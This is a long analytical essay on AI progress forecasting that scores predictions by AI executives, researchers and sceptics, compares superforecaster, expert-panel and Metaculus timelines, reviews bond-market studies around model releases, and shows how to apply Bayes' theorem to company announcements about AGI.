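The medians come from only 41 people, including six futurists and six "others". They also depend on how one interprets vague statements. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, Armstrong's midpoint method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

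AGI researchers may have predicted earlier dates because they knew more, or because optimists are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it. Public predictions can also skew early without anyone exaggerating, because people are more likely to announce a surprising date than a dull one. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such effects make the median public prediction less than a decade earlier than the median anonymous survey answer.

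Forecasters selected for optimism can still be right. In 2026, a date of 2033 looks far more plausible than 2101, and the people with the strongest reasons to be biased may prove more accurate.

### Today's leaders

Most of the statements in the next table come from jessicata's list. The verdicts are as of late November 2026 and follow the rules above. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Julian Schrittwieser is a researcher at Anthropic.

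| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Musk | 2025 | Superintelligence by next year "for sure" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI "probably" during this president's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
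| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Open, but already achieved |
| Amodei | August 2023 | AI that "could" pass for a well-educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Probably met |
| Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses", possibly by 2026 or 2027 | 2030, "almost certainly" | Open |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Failed |
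| Hassabis | 2025 | AI that can invent a theory like relativity, "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2030 | Open |
| Legg | Since 2011 | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | End of 2028 | Open |
| Huang | March 2024 | AI does well on any test people can set it | March 2029 | Open |
| Suleyman | 2025 | AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Schrittwieser | 2025 | Models work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met, on METR's measure |

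Most of the AGI dates haven't passed yet, so a slippage ratio isn't very informative for them. But a forecaster can calculate the drift in a leader's date by dividing how far the date has moved by the time between the predictions. In 2024 Musk's date was 2025, and a year later it was 2026, which gives a drift of 1. A drift of 1 means the speaker keeps predicting that AGI is the same number of years away. Musk's predictions about fully self-driving cars followed much the same pattern for a decade.

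Musk has also changed his definition of AGI. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face*, reports that in 2024 Musk defined it as smarter than the smartest human, and later as able to do "anything a human with a computer can do". In October 2025 Musk put the chance that his company's Grok 5 would reach AGI at "10 percent and rising". Soon afterwards he wrote that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". Almost any result would be consistent with the 10 percent estimate, but the later claim could be proved wrong. A careful record should include both. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that vague promises recover from disappointment more easily than narrow ones because promoters can redefine them.

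Legg's forecast has a drift of about zero. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of it by then. In 2025 he pointed out that this meant a 50% chance within three years. His date was 17 years away in 2011, within the suspicious cluster that Armstrong and Sotala identified, but he kept it as it approached. Neither outcome can prove a single 50% forecast wrong, but this one's stability is a reason to take it more seriously than Musk's, because Legg didn't bring his date forward when ChatGPT made AGI fashionable or push it back when progress seemed slow.

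Amodei's 2023 and 2025 predictions describe different abilities, though critics have treated them as one event and accused him of letting the date slide. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in "two or three years" AI might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. In February 2025, he spoke of a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, which critics took to be the same event, still two years off. An AI can talk like an educated person without being able to do original science. The earlier prediction has probably come true. In a shorter test in 2025, people took GPT-4.5 for a human most of the time, though nobody seems to have run a proper hour-long version.

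Schrittwieser's prediction was more specific. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, which was well beyond the prediction. An employer would expect someone working alone for a day to succeed more often.

In November 2025, OpenAI underestimated its own future progress. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and said it was pretty confident of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. The unit-distance disproof came in May 2026 and the Navier–Stokes proof in September. Few mathematicians would call the Navier–Stokes proof small, even if OpenAI's staff gave the agents a strong hint. If we date OpenAI's prediction of significant discoveries to January 2028, the proof came after ten months rather than the predicted 26, a slippage ratio of about 0.4.

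### Sceptics under the same rules

In early January 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of his ten tasks by the end of the year. jessicata scored this as correct. A reader objected that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code that one task requires, but even then Marcus would have been well within his limit. The prediction was fairly safe, since AI would have had to improve enormously in 12 months to refute it. He still deserves credit for naming tasks, a number and a date, which many of his opponents didn't do.

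Sceptics did worse when they made claims about what language models could never do. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering questions like that correctly. LeCun's wider argument about understanding the physical world may still be right, but his example poorly predicted what chatbots would soon be able to do.

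jessicata scored one of her own predictions as a failure. In 2023 she thought that by 2025 AI might manage a particular puzzle, which asks for 20 words with certain patterns of repetition, but would probably fail at similar ones that people find easy. She concluded that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Few people in this debate, on either side, publish verdicts against themselves.

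### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known prediction in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

The broadest reading covers all code written anywhere. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction on this reading, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into real products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for any exact figure, but the gap between 25% and 90% is so large that the grade is probably right. One start-up founder told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if the figure were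 90% for the visible parts of websites and apps, but he didn't claim this for software in general.

Readers of jessicata's list disagreed about what to count. She called Amodei's prediction "false in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a measure, since anyone can write a script that produces millions of useless lines. One reader replied that lines were still the natural measure of an amount of code, and noted that Amodei had been talking about jobs, so he probably meant code with some economic value.

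Amodei later defended the prediction by pointing to his own company. In October 2025 he gave Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, the impression that AI was now writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research charitably read the March prediction as being about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it wasn't true seven months after Amodei made it. That reading may be less charitable than it seems, because AI could write a larger share of the code at companies that produce routine websites, though Anthropic has the easiest access to Claude and the strongest reasons to use it.

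Some individuals reached the target well before the company did. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny runs Claude Code, the product that writes the code, so he is a very poor example of a typical case.

The best available measure is Anthropic's own statement that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's prediction. Anthropic would presumably have said "over 90%" if it could, so the slippage ratio by then was at least 14/6, or about 2.3, using the six-month end of his range. Using the three-month end, it was at least 14/3, or about 4.7. The second half of his prediction, that AI might write essentially all the code within 12 months, was also overdue.

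The 80% figure also makes Amodei's prediction hard to dismiss. VibeCodeHQ notes that Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. If it was 3% then and rose in a straight line to 80% in May 2026, it would have been about 39% in September 2025. Amodei would have been 51 percentage points too high that September, and someone who expected no change would have been 36 points too low. By May, Amodei would have been about ten points off and the person who expected no change at least 77. The real rise was probably less steady, but a forecaster who ignored the prediction because its deadline was unrealistic would soon have been much further off than one who believed it.

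Having AI write 90% of the code would have meant a smaller gain than many listeners assumed. If people write as much code as before and AI writes nine times that amount, the company produces ten times as much code. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. METR (2026) raises the possibility that some AI-written code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If that were true of all the AI-written code, total value would rise to between 1.45 and 2.8 times its old level (1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 and 1 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.8).

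METR also notes that AI may use more lines than a person would, and that researchers may produce some code just for fun. A version of its model that allows for a bigger speed-up on low-stakes code still gave a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. The median estimate was higher in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, reported by VibeCodeHQ, at about four times as much output. A forecaster should therefore score the share of code and the gain in productivity as separate predictions. Amodei's prediction about the share of code came true later than he predicted, and he never gave a number for productivity.

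In early 2026 Patel asked Amodei what had surprised him over the previous three years. Amodei answered that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about 2030 but very large for a prediction of three to six months.

### "Powerful AI" and the research intern

Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" has only a few months left. If "early 2027" ends on 31 March, the deadline is 24 or 25 months after the company made the prediction. Anthropic listed the abilities it had in mind, which makes the prediction easier to check, and progress on those abilities is uneven.

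- *Matching Nobel prize winners in most fields.* AI has come closest in mathematics, where an OpenAI model proved a result that had defeated experts for decades. Claude has designed working proteins, but neither company has shown anything comparable across most disciplines. One reader of jessicata's list pointed out that Anthropic was promising tasks a prize winner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not the years of work behind a prize. That makes the target easier but also harder to check.
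- *Using every interface that a person doing digital work uses.* Halperin's three hours of babysitting GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists suggest that AI still had some way to go in the summer of 2026.
- *Reasoning alone for hours, days or weeks.* METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 covers the hours and, at a 50% success rate, a little more than one working day. Later models do better. Weeks would be a big step beyond that.
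- *Interacting with the physical world.* Software can already control some laboratory equipment. Anthropic didn't say how much of this it expected, so almost any success could count.

The prediction is therefore still open but looks likely to fail if AI has to do all four. The slippage ratio will be about 1.5 if AI meets the full list in March 2028, and about 2.9 if it takes until the end of 2030. Both would be lower than Simon's ratios for chess and for human work.

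OpenAI's research intern is a more encouraging case for developers. In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals. The first, according to AI Prophecy Index, was an automated research intern that would use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, by September 2026. The second was a fully automated researcher by March 2028. He admitted that OpenAI might fail completely. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal.

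OpenAI's post on the milestone, *Research acceleration*, defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. That is compatible with the definition, and human interns need help too. But the word "automated" in the original announcement could suggest more independence than this, and the announcement hadn't named a test that outsiders could run. OpenAI met a goal it had set for itself, by its own measurements.

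A company's own goal is also easier to get right than a forecast about the world. OpenAI could put more people and chips on the project as the date approached, and it could decide how good a system had to be to count as an intern. No developer has that much control over whether AI writes most of the world's code. OpenAI will have the same advantage in March 2028 unless it publishes a test for its automated researcher well before then.

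### Short deadlines and AGI dates

The next table gives slippage ratios for some of the predictions above and for one more. In late 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. In January 2026 jessicata scored this as false, but by September an OpenAI model had solved one of the problems.

| Prediction | Time given | Time taken | Slippage ratio |
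|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 10 years | Almost 40 years | About 4 |
| Any human work (Simon, 1960) | 20 years | Over 66 years | Over 3.3 |
| 90% of code, at Anthropic (Amodei, 2025) | 6 months | Over 14 months | Over 2.3 |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | 30 years | At least 59 years | At least 2.0 |
| A Millennium problem (McLau, 2024) | 12–16 months | 20–24 months | 1.5–1.7 |
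| Research intern (Altman, 2025) | 11 months | 10 months | About 1, scored by OpenAI |
| Significant discoveries (OpenAI, 2025) | 26 months | 10 months | About 0.4 |

When leaders and enthusiasts were wrong, the event usually came later than they predicted. The late events in the table took 1.5 to 4 times as long as predicted. jessicata found the same tendency in predictions about 2025. But the events in both of OpenAI's predictions happened on time or early, so a forecaster who doubled every predicted wait would have underestimated how fast AI for mathematics was improving.

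The modern ratios are lower than the early ones, perhaps because today's developers predict things they can almost do already. Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code when Amodei made his prediction, and OpenAI already had a model that could win Olympiad gold. Simon, by contrast, had a program that proved simple theorems in logic. The ratios also don't show how long the delays were. The chess prediction came true 30 years late, while the code prediction was at least eight months late when Anthropic published its figure. The delay in the code prediction would have done far less damage to anyone's plans.

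Short-range claims about a particular ability have done better than dates for AGI. In the table of today's leaders, four such claims have come due, and three were met or probably met: Amodei's about an hour-long conversation, Schrittwieser's about a full working day and Altman's about an intern-level AI researcher. The exception was the claim that AI would write 90% of code. Only one prediction of broadly human-level AI has come due, Musk's for 2025, and it failed, as the older ones did. The other AGI dates haven't arrived yet. This comparison somewhat overstates the success of the short-range claims, because OpenAI scored one of them itself and METR's measure accepts a success rate of 50%.

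Three more predictions come due on 31 December 2026. OpenAI's prediction that AI would make small discoveries has already come true. Musk's prediction of superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", looks very unlikely to come true by then. So does Suleyman's prediction of agents with infinitely long time horizons, if taken literally.

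## How outside forecasters and markets responded

Industry leaders have tended to predict events too early. People with no model to sell have less reason to do that, but over the past four years many of them expected too little progress.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people who had predicted unusually well in earlier tournaments). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they spent four months making forecasts, debating them in teams and revising them, with rewards for both accuracy and good reasoning. They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

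Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those were about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI systems went on to achieve. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
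| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities had been about right, roughly one in ten such results would have happened, but all four did. Better language models drove all four, so this was closer to one big mistake than four separate ones.

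The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts did much better, but it still didn't beat extending the trend, which doesn't require deciding whether to believe a press release.

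### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the following year. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | Figure when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% after the o3 preview | 88% | 80.9% |
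| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after the o3 preview | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

AI Digest's forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the tournament's participants had. Their task was easier because they were forecasting only one year ahead. The two groups also differed in makeup. AI Digest recruited most of its forecasters through X and its newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, so a few may have had a commercial interest in it. Those who expected human-level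 machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest of the group.

The forecasters' biggest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Some of them reasonably assumed that companies would avoid reporting a high hacking score because it would bring scrutiny, and this assumption contributed to the error.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because it started from an old figure. OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion baseline dated from August 2024, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which from the later figure would have given about $22 billion and closed about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay, even though they were already more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone.

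### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, LEAP asked them to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

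The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It also cautioned that the benchmark's problems change over time, so models may score lower on later sets of problems, although the forecasting question will resolve at 33% or more regardless.

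The forecast was therefore too low, but the score is a rough measure of ability. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If its true success rate had been 14%, it would still have had about a 5% chance of solving at least five. Several developers were also trying, and only the best score counts, which made a lucky high score more likely.

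Much the same thing happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel predicted METR's figure for the longest task a model can complete with 80% success. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The new figure covered 84% of the expected rise, with more than seven months of the year left.

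### Where timelines stand

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports those answers and the panel's dates for AGI. The table sets them beside two other sources. One is Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts anyone can submit; its dates come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026. The other is a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues describe.

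| Who | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
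| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Metaculus's "first general AI system" needs robotic abilities, which LEAP's AGI doesn't, but it only has to pass a list of tests. The researchers' two dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart.

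The LEAP dates also look earlier than they are, because the median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Interpolating between the panel's published figures, the chance reaches 50% around 2057. The panel was predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already objected to a similar framing of an earlier question, and the institute revised its report in response.

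Superforecasters' answers about when AGI will arrive deserve only modest trust, because they varied with the wording of the question. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072.

The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project wrote that its dates had moved slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them, because its model and evidence had improved.

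### A date that moved later

The Metaculus median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while benchmark scores kept rising. The shift could mean that forecasters lost confidence in AI, but it could also have more mundane causes.

One reason a forecast can move later is that time has passed without the event. Suppose that in August 2025 a forecaster thought the event was equally likely to happen at any time in the next four years. Her median would be August 2027. If 11 months pass without the event and she learns nothing else, 37 months remain, and her median moves five and a half months, to January 2028. If she instead gave the event the same chance every month until it happened, with no end date, her median would move by the full 11 months.

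The question's criteria also affect when it resolves. They require a single system to pass a Turing test and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play, among other things. A record on FrontierMath doesn't bring the resolution date closer. Developers don't need to meet these criteria to sell a model, so the date depends partly on when someone chooses to run the test.

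A longer comparison supports these explanations. Hadshar reports that in October 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected the weak version in 2028 and the strong one in 2040. Nearly four years later, the forecast for the weak version was still 2028, but the forecast for the strong one had moved up to 2032. Forecasters who had lost faith in AI would probably not have brought the harder milestone forward by eight years, although some of that shift may have come before August 2025.

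### Forecasts around launches

The largest recorded shift in forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and their median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. Researchers could use both systems, so they were probably responding more to what the models did than to what OpenAI said about them.

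OpenAI's o3 preview comes closest to a test of how forecasters treat a claim they can't check, because only a small group could use the model. AI Digest's survey was open at the time, and the organisers later updated the starting scores to include the preview, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A sceptic who had discounted the claim to 10% would have been right about the o3 that OpenAI later released, but 24% was closer to the best score at the end of 2025, which was 40.7%. The survey mixed answers from before and after the preview, so it doesn't show how much the claim changed people's forecasts.

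The effect of GPT-5 is harder to isolate because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier, and OpenAI and DeepMind had announced their Olympiad results less than three weeks before. LEAP measured changes in opinion over a longer period. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, it asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. There were a dozen or so major launches between the two surveys, but average ratings rose only a little among those who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

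In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi compared Metaculus's median forecast date for the first general AI system about three weeks before and after each of 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The forecast moved earlier across 17 of the release dates and later across the other 13. If each direction were equally likely, 17 or more earlier moves would occur about 29% of the time, so launches didn't reliably bring the forecast date forward.

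This is how sensible forecasters should behave. Someone who is sure that the next launch will make her expect AGI sooner should change her forecast now. A good model can then lead forecasters to a later date if they expected a better one.

The forecasts in the table of timelines all predate Astra, so they can't show whether its launch changed anyone's forecast. Isolating the launch's effect would require daily forecasts from the first week of September, because OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof only five days after the launch.

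### Bond yields

Andrews and Farboodi mainly studied the bond market, where investors lose money when they are wrong. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. Share prices can rise because investors expect one company to earn more, but US government bonds pay nothing extra if AI makes companies rich. Changes in their yields are therefore better evidence of what investors expect for the whole economy.

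In the simplest economic model, the long-term yield after inflation is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γ × g.

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The term δ is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings pointless, either because everyone is dead or because everything is abundant. People who expect to become much richer, or to die soon, save less and demand a higher return. If launches convince investors that AI will bring rapid growth or extinction, yields should rise.

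Bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. Using the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which isn't strong evidence. A second method, which shifts the bond data in time and keeps the release dates fixed, gave 8% and 15% for the same windows.

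The result is stronger for the 17 releases around which the Metaculus date moved earlier, with corrected figures of 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. The other 13 releases had no detectable effect. Dropping any single release changed little, but dropping certain groups of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. This matters because other news can affect the result. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before GPT-4 came out.

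Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release. Some outsiders get early access to models, so information may have leaked. The timing means the study can't separate the response to a developer's claim from the response to the model itself.

### What falling yields could mean

Under the simple model, the measured drop means that investors took the releases as bad news about growth or good news about survival. With γ = 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or δ by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

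Bond yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. If most of the gains go to shareholders, households that hold safe bonds might expect to be poorer and so save more. The gains could also go to rich people, who save a larger share of their income and put some of those savings into bonds.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, questions whether falling yields mean bad news for growth. It argues that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern around releases in the price of insurance against a US government default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

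*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Daniel Björkegren, 2025) extended the study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose around those releases and fell around closed ones. This fits the explanations about who gains, since investors may expect open models to spread the benefits more widely, but with so few releases this is a guess.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Marginal Revolution's post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" above the abstract of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously. The two views are closer than they look, because yields show no sign of the boom that the simple economic model would predict, but do seem to move when new AI models are released. Forecasters can't infer a date for AGI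 from either fact.

The same study found no consistent response in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. Investors knew that new models were coming, and a launch that meets expectations gives them no reason to pay more.

### Too much discount or too little

The tournament's participants gave Olympiad gold a low probability in 2022, long before any company claimed it, so their forecast shows that they underestimated progress, not that they discounted announcements. Still, a forecaster deciding which group's judgment to follow can compare how the groups did on each type of question.

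Expert panels and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI benchmark scores and revenue, so they would probably have done better by discounting developers' claims less. They may also have underestimated AI's discoveries. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year, and OpenAI's proof came within a year. One early success can't refute a 60% forecast, but it is consistent with experts underestimating AI.

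Forecasters have erred in both directions on AI's effects in the wider world. AI Digest's forecasters greatly underestimated revenue and predicted three times as much public concern as there was.

Forecasts about AGI itself can't be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues note that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what industry leaders say about superintelligence, and either side could be right. Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions didn't help to choose between them, because it had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, though only five of the experts answered.

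## How to calculate the discount

How far an announcement should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the company was to make it if it was true than if it was false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, uses that ratio to calculate the new probability. Company leaders have tended to give dates that were too early, and many outside forecasters have expected too little progress, but neither fact settles how much weight a particular announcement deserves. The probabilities in the examples are illustrative guesses.

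### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Let H be the hypothesis that an AI system has reached some threshold, and let E be the company's declaration that it has. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that H is true after the declaration:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where the vertical bar means "given". The same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the chance that H is false. Dividing one by the other gets rid of P(E) and leaves

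P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The odds on H after the announcement (the left side) equal the odds before it (the first bracket) multiplied by the likelihood ratio (the second bracket).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that the company has reached the threshold, which is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. She thinks the company would be 90% likely to declare that it had reached the threshold if it had, and 60% likely if it hadn't. When the company makes the declaration, she multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, to get new odds of 0.167. Dividing 0.167 by 1 + 0.167 gives a new probability of 14%.

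Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 situations like this one, the company has reached the threshold in 100 and declares that it has in 90 of those. In the other 900, it falsely declares that it has reached the threshold 540 times. Of the 630 declarations, 90 are true, which is 14%.

Suppose an independent tester would report success with probability 0.8 if the system had reached the threshold and 0.1 if it hadn't. The ratio is 8, so the same 10% becomes 47%. The tester misses more real successes than the company does, but gives far fewer false alarms.

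The chance of a false declaration is the hardest number to estimate. A forecaster can start with the speaker's earlier statements. Huang has declared AGI three times, so a fourth declaration would have a ratio close to 1.

### Silence and half-statements

A company that would announce a real success with probability 0.9 would stay silent about one with probability 0.1. If it had fallen short, it would stay silent with probability 0.4. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and lowers the forecaster's probability of a real success from 10% to just under 3%.

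Before the launch, she sees a 63% chance of a declaration and a 37% chance of silence. Her two possible estimates, weighted by those chances, average exactly 10%. If she would raise her forecast after a declaration, she has to lower it after silence.

A company's silence should change the forecast only when the company had an occasion to speak. On an ordinary weekday, it might stay silent with probability 0.99 if it had reached the threshold and 0.995 if it hadn't, so its silence barely changes the forecast. Silence is much more informative at a launch briefing where reporters ask about AGI.

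Companies can also say something in between. The next table splits the declarations in the example into formal and informal ones.

| What the company does | Probability if reached | Probability if not | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares it formally | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| Makes an informal remark | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 7% |
| Stays silent | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3% |

With these numbers, a remark like Brockman's about the "AGI era" should slightly lower the forecast, because a company that had built AGI would often have declared it formally. But whether the remark raises or lowers the forecast depends on how likely a formal declaration would be, and OpenAI might avoid one even if it had built AGI, for example to keep regulators calm. If OpenAI had a 0.1 chance of formally declaring a real success and a 0.8 chance of only remarking on it informally, the remark would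 have a likelihood ratio of 1.45 and raise the estimate to 14%.

### Several executives, one claim

If three executives each declare AGI and each declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios gives 3.4, which raises the forecaster's probability from 10% to 27%. Multiplying them is correct only if each executive would have spoken regardless of the others.

When statements are linked, the likelihood ratio for each new speaker has to be conditional on the earlier statements. Suppose one executive has declared AGI, and a business partner would then echo the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.75 if it were false. The echo has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. The original declaration and two such echoes have a combined ratio of 1.7, which raises a 10% forecast to only 16%.

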